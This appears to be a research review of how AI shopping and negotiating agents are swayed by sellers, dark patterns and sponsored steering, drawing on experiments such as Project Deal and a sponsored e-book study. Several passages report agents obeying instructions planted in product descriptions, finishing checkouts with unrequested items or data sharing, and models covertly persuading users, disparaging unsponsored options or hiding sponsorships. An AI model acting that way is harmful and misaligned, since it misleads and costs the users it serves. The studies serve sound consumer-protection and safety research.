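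For GPT-4o, adding the sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" to a product's description offset a price difference of about 13%, or $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. When prices were equal, GPT-4o also chose the product with a neutral factual sentence almost every time, but that sentence offset a difference of only 2%. Expert recommendations were worth about 20%, but the experts had to be relevant to the product. A recommendation from "audio experts" did almost nothing for a coffee machine.

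Other models gave different results. The best-seller sentence was worth only 1.8% to Claude Sonnet and 13.4% to Llama 3.3 70B. "Only a few left in stock", a common message in selling to humans, was worth at most 2% to any model that engaged with the task. Claude Sonnet chose the product with this message just 19% of the time when prices were equal. The scarcity badge in ACES also had no effect or a slightly negative one. A seller would probably gain little by showing Ruth's agent a countdown clock.

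The price-equivalent measures how much a claim influences an agent, not whether the agent is wrong to be influenced. If 10,000 people really bought the headphones, that is some evidence that they are good, and paying a little more for them could be sensible. Buecheler and colleagues stipulated that every claim was true, whereas a real agent has to judge whether it is. They also used only six pairs of products in each of two categories, and mostly older models.

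Buecheler and colleagues found a much smaller effect of position than ACES did. Being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price to the price-sensitive models. In ACES, a seller whose product moved to the top row could roughly double its price, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 would still buy it as often. The most likely explanation is that Buecheler and colleagues measured position with two products that were identical except for price, which made the price difference obvious. An agent can rely more on position when it chooses among eight products that differ in many ways, as in ACES, and real shops are more like that.

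### Sellers who write for agents

Once sellers know what an agent responds to, they can tailor their product descriptions to it. Allouah and colleagues tested this by having a second AI model act as a seller. They gave it the shop page, one product's features and every competitor's sales, and told it to rewrite that product's description without inventing features or stuffing the text with irrelevant keywords. They then repeated the same 200 shopping trials with the new description.

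The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. But three quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, while a few had very large effects, including a gain of 21.8 points for a mousepad. A seller could cheaply try many versions and keep the one that works.

Only one of the eight sellers rewrote its description in each trial. If all eight did, much of the advantage might cancel out. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether competition would shrink or enlarge the effect.

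Rewriting could benefit buyers if it pushed sellers to include useful facts, but the evidence is discouraging. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how agents choose between listings for software tools. Combining several kinds of praise in a listing raised its share by 43 to 44 points with two small models, and the agents gave verifiable claims no more weight than unverifiable ones. If agents treat shoe listings the same way, a shop would gain as much from writing "loved by experts" as from stating the width of the toe box.

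### The first offer usually wins

When agents can talk to sellers, the timing of an offer also matters. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which Microsoft researchers studied this. Assistant agents acted for customers who wanted a Mexican meal or a contractor, and service agents acted for the businesses. The assistants searched, sent messages, received proposals and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all synthetic.

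Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music. The researchers scored a purchase as

utility = value × fit − price

where the value was twice the average price of the items, and fit was 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 otherwise. If a meal usually costs $20, a complete order at $17 gives the customer $40 − $17 = $23. If the restaurant lacks the live music, the customer is $17 worse off.

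When given the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse with an ordinary keyword search. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 cut customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini contacted all of them but got no better results.

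These agents mostly didn't compare the proposals they received. They accepted the first one 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third, which gave the quickest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The least extreme case was GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, which accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. These results count against the theory that agents will help people mainly by searching more widely than a person would, because an agent that searches widely also needs to compare what it finds.

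In such a market, a restaurant gains more by replying faster than by improving its food. The order of the search results hardly mattered to the stronger models. Order mattered more in ACES, but there the agent bought straight from the page, whereas here it used the page only to choose whom to write to. To reduce the advantage of replying first, Ruth could tell her agent to collect three offers before accepting any, or the marketplace could hold offers back and release them together, but Bansal and colleagues tested neither remedy.

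In tests of dishonest sellers, some businesses added fake credentials to their descriptions, while others invented crowds of happy customers or spread scare stories about competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tactics, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, paid the manipulative businesses more often.

Businesses also tried planting instructions to the agent in their descriptions, which often led the weaker models to send them every payment. Web pages can hide such instructions from human visitors. This is more a security problem than a sales technique, and even an agent that chooses products well needs protection against it.

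### Dark patterns

A dark pattern is an interface design, such as a pre-ticked box, that leads users into choices they did not intend. Designers aimed these tricks at people, who are often tired or in a hurry. One might expect AI agents to resist them better, since software doesn't get tired or feel rushed.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested six agents on 16 dark patterns. They built a separate mock website for each pattern, modelled on popular shops, social media and video services. Four agents were general models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) that operated a browser through a tool called Browser Use. The other two, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, were commercial products built to operate a computer. The instructions allowed every agent to give up on a task.

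All six agents resisted false urgency, scarcity claims, social proof, emotional language and shaming, but rarely knowingly. No agent identified more than six of the 16 patterns in its written reasoning, and most identified three or four. GPT-4o, for example, avoided the manipulation on an emotionally loaded page by choosing the first reasonably priced item, without mentioning the manipulation. The same method could fail on a page where the first item is the manipulative offer.

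The agents did worst when they had to undo something. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 both noticed a ticked box that shared the user's information, and both left it ticked, reasoning that the task didn't require them to change it. Claude 3.7 also noticed that an extra item had appeared in the shopping cart and checked out anyway. Tang and colleagues conclude that the agents put finishing the task ahead of protecting the user whenever protection took extra steps. However, an agent's written reasoning may not reveal why it acted as it did.

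Only the two commercial agents had the safeguard of asking the user before certain actions. Claude Computer Use asked before accepting terms of service, and Operator also asked before creating an account or sharing a location.

In the second half of the study, 22 people did the same tasks, each doing eight alone and supervising Operator on the other eight. The table compares how often people and the four general models avoided some of the patterns.

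| Pattern | The four general models | People alone | People supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra item in the cart | All fell for it | 70% avoided it | 100% avoided it |
| Pre-selected setting | All fell for it | 33% | 80% |
| Forced disclosure of data | All fell for it | 25% | 50% |
| Confusingly worded question | Three fell for it | 45% | 82% |
| Shaming | All avoided it | 100% | 100% |

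People and agents had trouble with many of the same patterns, but for different reasons. People skimmed the page, or thought having to register was normal because other sites require it too. But when an extra item appeared in the cart, most people removed it because they could see it wasn't what they had come for.

Tang and colleagues report that supervision made people less likely to fall for a pattern in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show an improvement in only ten. In four others, people working alone already avoided the pattern every time, so supervision couldn't improve the result. In the last two, social proof and forced registration, results were worse with supervision. Each percentage comes from about 11 people, so one person changes it by roughly nine points.

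The comparison also overstates the benefit of supervision. Operator had avoided the extra item by itself in the first half of the study, so its supervisors may have contributed little to their perfect score. Participants also watched recordings of Operator, and could pause, let the recording run to signal approval, or skip the task if they disagreed. Skipping counted as avoiding the pattern, so part of the improvement came from people abandoning tasks that a real user would still want done.

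Supervision also had drawbacks. People tended to look only at what the agent was looking at. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone, and one participant realised only later that the agent had chosen a smaller pack of bin bags than they would have. Supervising was also tiring. Eight people described switching between the agent's written plan and the live page, and 13 had to guess why the agent had done something. People also felt they had lost control over choices they wanted to make themselves, especially those involving money. They were happy for the agent to fill in forms, but several wanted it to offer them a few options and wait for them to choose. Better-designed permission prompts might reduce some of these problems.

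### Newer models and the same traps

The agents in that study run on models from 2024 and early 2025. Experiments from 2026 suggest that newer models handle obvious tricks better but still miss subtle changes to an order.

Shi and colleagues tested five models on 45 shopping tasks with seven kinds of deception. GPT-5.1 ignored nearly all pop-ups and banners, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not, and it clicked every time on pop-ups that another model had written to match the user's goal. When the cart contained an unrequested donation or the total was 20% too high, every model that reached the checkout went ahead with the purchase every time.

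Those results came from a prompt that included a general warning. The researchers also tried detailed rules, including one to check the cart and add up the total before paying. With these rules, GPT-5.1 accepted the donation only 11% of the time, but it completed only 9% of purchases, down from 53%. It still accepted the inflated total every time, and began to catch the overcharge only when the total was 50% or 100% too high. Adding up a bill takes no judgment, so ordinary software could do this check before every payment.

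*Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) repeated these tests in September with GPT-5.6-Luna. The model went wrong in 118 of 315 runs, and 78 of those failures were in the 90 runs with a misleading link or an inflated total. On a second benchmark, TrickyArena, it fell for 29.5% of single patterns and 54.4% of combinations. The paper cites an average of 41% for six earlier agents on TrickyArena's single patterns, and a rate of more than 70% of tasks on another benchmark, *DECEPTICON* (2025). Such rates depend heavily on which traps the researchers choose, so Ruth can't use them to predict how often her agent will go wrong in a real shop.

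*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), which introduced TrickyArena, found that the more capable agents were the most susceptible to dark patterns, partly because the weaker ones got lost before reaching them.

Yang and colleagues also built a defence called Veer. Before each step, it compares what the step would do on the current page with what the user asked for. For example, if the cart contains a warranty the user didn't ask for, pressing "checkout" would buy it, so Veer plans how to remove the warranty, removes it, checks that the removal worked and then lets the agent continue. This cut the rate for single patterns from 29.5% to 4.5%, and for combinations from 54.4% to 14.7%. For single patterns, the agent safely completed 85.2% of its tasks with Veer, compared with 60.2% without it. It safely completed only 50% when Veer blocked the risky step without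 repairing the page.

A written warning in the prompt helped much less, with rates of 17% and 50%. Veer's own developers tested it on mock websites, but the results held for two agent designs and two models. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested human supervisors, so the evidence on supervised agents still comes from Operator as it was in 2025.

### When many buyers share a model

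Many of human shoppers' mistakes cancel out across thousands of purchases because people have different bad habits, but agents that use the same model all err in the same direction.

In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, demand was sometimes concentrated on a few products, and some brands of stapler never sold. Among fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit model 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. A brand's sales could therefore depend on which assistant is popular that year. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) adds that even competing models may choose more alike than people do, because their developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. The fitness watch results show that large differences between models remain for now.

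Shared habits also make manipulation more profitable, because a description that works on one copy of a model will tend to work on the others, while a trick that works on one human shopper may fail on the next. If the mousepad result held in a real market with 100,000 purchases through that model, one rewritten description would bring in 21,800 extra sales. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models a market in which sellers and platforms can both exploit such a bias. It assumes that position counts for eight to ten times as much as differences in quality and price, which fits some of the 2025 models better than others.

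Honest sellers also face the risk that a provider's model update will change which products its agents choose. A shoemaker could lose a large part of its sales in a day without changing its shoes, price or website.

Shared biases could also work in buyers' favour. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) discusses a theoretical result in which agents' distorted choices push sellers to lower their prices, leaving consumers better off despite the agents' mistakes. For example, if every agent gave price slightly too much weight, Ruth might get slightly worse shoes for much less money. This depends on the direction of the bias, and a bias towards products with badges or in the top rows gives sellers no reason to charge less.

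For now, agents place too few orders to move most markets, but those orders are already concentrated. One agent, Meta's Muse, placed about half of the agent orders that Forter saw in late November.

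## When the shopping assistant works for someone else

Sellers have to influence Ruth's agent through the pages it reads. The company that provides the agent can instruct the model directly to favour certain products, and it may have a financial reason to. It might sell advertisements, take a commission from shops or charge a fee on each purchase, as Meta hopes to do with Muse. Steering means influencing a user's choice to benefit someone other than the user.

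Search engines have had this conflict for decades, but they show advertisements in separate slots, which people can learn to scroll past. An AI assistant selects the products, describes them and answers questions about them, so an advertisement can be part of the answer itself. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a travel assistant that compresses ten options into one sentence of advice, which leaves no separate listing to label "sponsored".

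*Commercialized Generative AI* (2023) showed that basic prompting could insert ads into generated answers. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), prompting a model to serve ads lowered its scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%. ChatGPT's advertising has since reached a rate of $1 billion a year, less than 200 days after launch, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The company aims for $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026).

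Advertising also pays for services that users want. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of AI platforms, finds that ad revenue can make it profitable to serve people who would get no useful service if subscriptions were the only income. A legal cap on ads would therefore reduce both commercial interference and the money available to provide good answers.

### Four ways to influence a choice

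Suppose a shoemaker pays Ruth's provider to promote a $145 pair, but a $110 pair would suit her just as well. The provider could steer her in four ways.

| Kind of influence | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Placement | Shows the $145 pair first but describes both pairs neutrally |
| Open persuasion | Praises the $145 pair and urges her to buy it, with or without a label |
| Concealed persuasion | Makes the case for the $145 pair while hiding that it has a favourite |
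| Omission | Leaves out the $110 pair, its free returns, or the shoemaker's payment |

An assistant can combine these. Omission is the hardest to notice, because Ruth would have to know what was missing.

### An experiment with sponsored books

The best evidence on how well steering works comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one to receive after the study, from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles priced between $2.99 and $10. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to an assistant running on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b.

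The software picked one in five books at random to treat as sponsored. If promotion had no effect, people would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

Each participant saw one of five versions of the shop. One was a search page that put two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. In the simplest chat version, the assistant also showed sponsored books first but used their ordinary catalogue descriptions. In a second chat version, the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to choose sponsored books. A third also warned people that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelled each of those products "Sponsored". In the last, the researchers told the model to persuade people without letting them notice.

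Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of a participant's named books that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
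| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from search to chat made little difference by itself, and the gap between the first two rows could be due to chance. Instructing the models to persuade had a large effect, and the five models didn't differ significantly in how persuasive they were.

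Most people who failed to identify the sponsored books had not noticed any bias. Only 22.3% of those who faced unlabelled persuasion reported any, but 80% of the books they named were sponsored. When the model concealed its aim, 14.6% reported bias. Concealment also made the persuasion less effective for the advertiser, halving the excess over the 20% baseline.

The warning and labels lowered the selection rate by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues planned for about 400 people per group, enough to detect a difference of roughly ten points, so they could have missed a smaller benefit. The labelled and unlabelled groups also took part a few weeks apart, which makes the comparison less certain. But even a ten-point reduction would have left people choosing sponsored books more than twice as often as they did with search.

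### How the assistants persuaded people

From the transcripts, Salvi and colleagues catalogued eleven strategies. Six of them promote a book:

- superlatives and emotional language
- appeals to its popularity
- links to the reader's stated tastes
- plausible claims that the catalogue can't confirm
- outright false claims
- presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality

The other five disparage a book:

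- caveats and warnings
- flat descriptions that give no reason to read it
- unfavourable comparisons with another recommended book
- negative claims that the catalogue can't confirm
- false negative claims

When the model was not told to hide its aim, it used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for unsponsored ones. It also linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes 65 points more often and described them in 67 more words on average. It added caveats to unsponsored books 55 points more often. It rarely lied, and false claims in a book's favor were only 3 points more common for sponsored books.

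Disparaging the alternatives was more closely associated with sponsored choices than praising the sponsored book was. Readers were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model attached caveats to every unsponsored book and no sponsored one than when it treated all books alike. The difference was 19 points when the model described only the unsponsored books flatly, and 12 points when it linked only the sponsored books to the reader's tastes. These are only associations, because the models chose their own strategies and may have adapted them to people who were already easy to persuade.

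This pattern may help explain why the labels had so little effect. A label marks the sponsored book, but much of the bias was in what the assistant wrote about the other books, which had no label. If Ruth reads that the $110 pair "may not suit everyone", nothing on the screen shows her that the shoemaker's payment led to the remark.

When told to be subtle, the models mostly stopped giving unsponsored books flat descriptions and made personal appeals half as often. They kept most of the caveats, which sound like ordinary honest advice.

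### How much harm steering does

Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people valued the books they had chosen. Participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, depending on the version, and none of the differences between versions was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the assistants had created real conviction, since persuaded people kept their books as often as anyone else.

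However, the test could hardly show whether persuaded readers ended up with worse books, because in every version most people preferred a dollar to the book they had just picked. Steering was also unlikely to do much harm here, since the assistant promoted one of five books that a search had already matched to the reader's request, and no book cost more than $10.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups, or about one in seven of those who had first kept it. It fell by 3.2 points with chat placement and by 1.2 points with search, though the drop with search was not statistically significant. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels, so they had evidently not learned everything they would have wanted to know from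 the labels.

Most people still kept their books, and nobody lost much money. But out of every 100 people who talked to the persuasive assistant, about 39 more chose a sponsored book than would have with search, and only 22 noticed any bias. Whether the people who didn't notice were harmed depends on whether a good outcome excuses hidden influence. Ruth might be happy with the $145 shoes and still object to getting a sales pitch when she had asked for advice.

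Real sponsors, unlike randomly chosen ones, may also charge more because they have to recover the cost of promotion. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a travel assistant would recommend a sponsored flight over a cheaper one. The prompt encouraged the assistant to favour certain airlines but did not order it to. It had to choose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at little more than half the price. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

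On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test and separated the user's wealth from the company's commission. The recommendations of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, depended far more on whether the user could afford the expensive flight than on how much the company stood to gain. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate at which it recommended that flight by 78 to 80 percentage points, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 points.

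Wu and colleagues also examined what assistants leave out. When a user asked to book a particular airline, the assistant often mentioned a sponsored alternative anyway. It omitted the sponsorship in 65% of those cases on average and the price in 21%, though the researchers found no false statements about the flights. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably, but it failed to disclose the sponsorship at least 95% of the time.

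In the most harmful scenario tested, the user was in financial distress and the sponsor was a payday lender. GPT-5.1 recommended the lender in 71% of trials. In the replication by Maier and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials. These tests had no human participants, so they measure what assistants recommend, not what people would buy or borrow.

In all these experiments, the researchers told the model to favour sponsors. The results show what a provider could achieve, but not that any commercial assistant currently favours sponsors.

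### What the main assistants promise

OpenAI says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and appear separately from them, with a clear label. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's earlier reactions to ads. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks, and never see the chats.

Adults on the Free and Go plans see these ads. The more expensive plans have none, and free users can opt out if they accept fewer daily messages. OpenAI does not show ads to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18, and it does not place ads near sensitive topics such as health and politics. Users can dismiss an ad, find out why they saw it, delete their advertising data and turn off personalisation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October the service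 covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it.

This policy allows sponsored placement without letting the assistant persuade people to buy, and the e-book experiment gives it some support. When the assistant put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, people chose the sponsored ones only slightly more often than chance. OpenAI's separation should be stricter, since it keeps ads out of the recommendations altogether.

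Outsiders can't easily check that the separation holds. OpenAI reported in March that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but a company could see the same result if its assistant were steering people successfully. In the e-book experiment, people who talked to the persuasive assistants were more satisfied with the experience than people who used search.

Even if ads don't change ChatGPT's answers, the conversation also affects which ads appear. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several messages and runs the auction for the ad space. If Ruth tells ChatGPT that her last pair of shoes pinched, she could see an ad for wide shoes. The ad may be useful to her, but it also lets a seller reach her while she is deciding.

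In September OpenAI began testing "Sponsored Agents". OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* explains that clicking on an ad opens a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. This keeps the seller's pitch out of ChatGPT's own answers. But Ruth would be talking to a seller's agent inside an app she uses for impartial advice, and the labelled version of the e-book experiment suggests that knowing about the promotion may not protect her much.

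Google puts ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. Sood (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* that Google has promised clear labels and announced in October that it would expand the ads to ten more countries and, in the US, show them in answers to follow-up questions. Ads have since appeared as late as the fourth follow-up question, and US advertisers can't opt out of these placements, according to *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026). *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) describes a single answer with four sponsored placements.

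Labels need to be clear to be useful. In October Google appeared to be testing a product list under a heading that could read "Sponsored" or "All products". Schwartz (2026) studied screenshots of the test in *Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products* and wasn't sure whether the items under "All products" were paid for. He reports on search engines for a living, so an ordinary shopper would probably do no better.

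In January, Google's separate Gemini app had no ads and the company said it had no current plans for them, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026). *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026) reports that by December the company was preparing to introduce ads and to use conversations to identify when a user might want to buy something. So if Ruth chooses an assistant for its advertising policy, she can't assume the policy will last.

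*LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes an auction in which brands bid for a stronger presence in a model's answers. The system adjusts the model's internal activity so that it mentions the winning brand more prominently, and the pricing discourages changes that would spoil the answer. A label could not separate the advertisement from the rest of the answer, because the payment would have shaped all of it.

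### What consumer law covers

In the United States, the main rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive commercial practices. As Wu and colleagues explain, this can cover an advertisement that looks like an objective ranking but orders products by undisclosed payments. It can also cover hidden fees and unfair price comparisons. An assistant that concealed a sponsorship, as most models did in their flight test, could therefore expose its provider to legal action.

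Article 25 of the European Union's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that distort or impair people's ability to make free and informed decisions. China has had rules on recommendation algorithms since 2022. Liu argues that these laws identify the harm but don't specify how a company should measure whether its assistant causes it.

Another problem is that much of this law relies on disclosure. A provider that warned users, labelled every sponsored product and avoided false statements would probably satisfy the main disclosure rules. The labelled version of the e-book experiment did all three, and more than half of the participants still chose a sponsored book. To prevent this kind of steering, a law would have to limit what the assistant may do for sponsors, for example by forbidding it to disparage products whose makers haven't paid.

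### Loyalty, audits and second opinions

A duty of loyalty would go further and make the provider put Ruth's interests before its own, as the law already requires of trustees and many other people who act for someone else. Liu points to the EU's "best execution" rule for financial trading, which requires brokers to seek the best available result for their clients, as a possible model. A broker's loyalty is easier to measure, because the client's price for a share can be compared with the market price, while there is no similar benchmark for how well shoes fit.

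Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, is studying loyal agents with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. Consumer Reports' *Enhancing Trust in Agentic Commerce* presents two prototypes. In one, the organisation's own assistant recommends a steel pan based on Consumer Reports' independent tests and then buys it. In the other, another company's shopping agent pays Consumer Reports for its blender ratings and shows them to the user. Neither prototype is open to the public, and a demonstration can't show whether people end up with better products.

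Telling an assistant to be loyal to the customer doesn't guarantee that it will be. Wu and colleagues instructed their assistants to consider only the customer's interests, which reduced sponsored recommendations in many models but often didn't eliminate them. With the same instruction, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more, often over 90% of the time. A provider with a legal duty of loyalty would need to test its assistant's recommendations or withhold the sponsors' identities from the model.

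Outside audits could do that testing. In TourMart, Liu shows a simulated traveller the same travel package twice, once with a message from an assistant that knows it earns a commission and once with a plain list of facts. The traveller accepts if the package's value minus its price, plus the effect of the message, is high enough. In the main test, the message could raise or lower this total by at most 5% of the traveller's budget, or $50 on a budget of $1,000. Liu measures steering by the difference in acceptance rates between the two versions.

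When one model played the traveller, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.69 percentage points, or 11 extra acceptances in 143 pairs. With another model, the increase was 3.5 points, and the effect was statistically significant only in a larger follow-up. Liu selected travellers close to their threshold, so these numbers don't apply to travellers in general. The comparison also mixes two effects, because a sales message might win more customers than a list of facts even if the assistant favoured nobody.

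The basic method used by Salvi and colleagues is still promising for audits. With a provider's cooperation, an auditor could randomly change which products count as sponsored and check whether the assistant recommends products more often when they are sponsored. Without it, an outsider can't see the assistant's instructions or who paid, and would have to infer any bias from its answers.

Ruth can also protect herself to some extent. In the flight test, Maier and colleagues added a short instruction to the user's message asking for a neutral table comparing every flight, and then for the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1% across ten open models and from 53% to zero across two OpenAI models.

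The paper's title credits the table, but the instruction also told the assistant to choose by price. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight, without a table, lowered the rate to 2.4% in the open models and 6.5% in the OpenAI ones, so most of the reduction seems to come from giving the assistant a clear criterion. For shoes, Ruth could ask for a table of every pair with a wide toe under $150, with prices and return policies, and tell the agent how to choose between them. Nobody has tested this on purchases where several qualities matter, and the table doesn't help if the assistant leaves a pair out of it.

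A second agent could check the first one's advice. Salvi and colleagues used GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro to find the eleven strategies in their transcripts, and counted a strategy as present only when all three models agreed. The results closely matched human coders' labels, with an average F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Models can evidently recognise slanted advice when given definitions of what to look for and the catalogue to compare the advice with.

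The models scored lower, at 0.80, on flat descriptions, one of the strategies most closely associated with successful steering. They worked on finished conversations, and the researchers did not test whether a warning mid-conversation would change what people chose. A checker would have to search the shops itself to catch an omitted product, and it should come from a company that doesn't earn money from the same sellers.

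## Negotiating on a person's behalf

The shoes Ruth is buying have a price tag, so her agent can mostly just accept the price or look elsewhere. The bicycle she is selling has no fixed price, so what she gets for it depends on which buyers turn up and how well her agent haggles, and some agents haggle much better than others.

### What there is to divide

In Project Deal, the marketplace for Anthropic staff, one participant's agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65. In a parallel copy of the market, an agent running on a weaker model sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

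If the seller would have taken as little as $30 and the buyer would have paid as much as $70, those amounts would be their reservation prices, and the $40 between them would be the bargaining surplus. The $30 and $70 are made up, but the two sale prices come from Project Deal.

| Sale price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | $35 | $5 |
| $38 | $8 | $32 |

The buyer and seller both gain whether the price is $38 or $65, and their gains always add up to $40. Haggling over a single price only changes how they split the $40, which they lose only if they fail to agree. A seller with a poor negotiator may be content with $38 because she would have taken $30 and doesn't know that a better negotiator could have got her $65.

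Economists' standard account of where the price ends up is Ariel Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). The two sides take turns making offers, and every round of delay costs them something. Let *s* be the fraction of a deal's value that the seller still has after waiting one round, and *b* the same fraction for the buyer. If the seller makes the first offer and both reason perfectly, the seller's share of the surplus is

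(1 − *b*) / (1 − *s* × *b*)

A patient seller (*s* = 0.9) who faces an impatient buyer (*b* = 0.6) gets 0.4 / 0.46, or 87% of the $40, for a price of about $65. If the two numbers are swapped, the seller gets 22%, for a price of about $39. These results match the real prices only because the numbers were chosen to fit, and nothing suggests that patience decided the price of the folding bicycle. The model also assumes that each side knows the other's limits, which real hagglers try to hide. But the model explains why someone who can wait usually gets a better price.

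### Project Deal

Anthropic ran the market for a week in December 2025 and published the results in April 2026. The 69 participants were employees at its San Francisco office, and each had $100 to spend. Claude's interviews with them lasted less than ten minutes. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the company's Slack. Nobody could intervene, and the agents never asked their owners to approve a deal.

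Four copies of the market ran at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants later exchanged actual goods based on the deals made in one of the Opus-only markets, but they didn't know which market was real until they had completed a survey.

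In the real market, the 186 deals came from more than 500 listed items and were worth just over $4,000 in total. In one of the odder deals, a man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

Anthropic compared the models using the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences were about 13% and 12% of the average price, which was $20.05. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each.

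The bicycle is among the most extreme cases, along with a lab-grown ruby that Opus sold for $65 and Haiku for $35. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That gap is more than twice the $2.45 that Anthropic found when it compared the same items, so much of it probably comes from differences in the goods. Even the item-by-item figures have a weakness, because agents chose whom to deal with. Opus may have found keener buyers rather than bargained better with the same ones, although the seller gets the same money either way.

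People represented by Haiku, the weaker model, didn't seem to notice a disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's deals 4.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Anthropic also asked participants to rank the four bundles of things their agents had bought and sold. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus bundle and 11 the Haiku bundle. If all 28 had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

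The rankings could be due to chance, but they don't show that people were indifferent, because a test with only 28 people would probably have missed a moderate preference for Opus. People may also care more about getting something they want than about saving $2.45 on it. Still, the participants saw the results of all four markets before they answered, while an ordinary seller like Ruth would see only one price and have nothing to compare it with.

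Aggressive instructions had no clear benefit for sellers or buyers. Sellers who gave them were about 5 percentage points more likely to sell an item, though that difference could easily be chance. Their items sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, the advantage shrank to around $1 and was not statistically significant. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions paid 56 cents more, if anything.

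Project Deal is decent evidence that asking for toughness achieves little, but poor evidence that instructions in general don't matter. In the used-car experiment, written instructions explained most of the differences between agents. People in that experiment wrote whole strategies, while a request to "lowball at first" in Project Deal was a single remark in a short interview.

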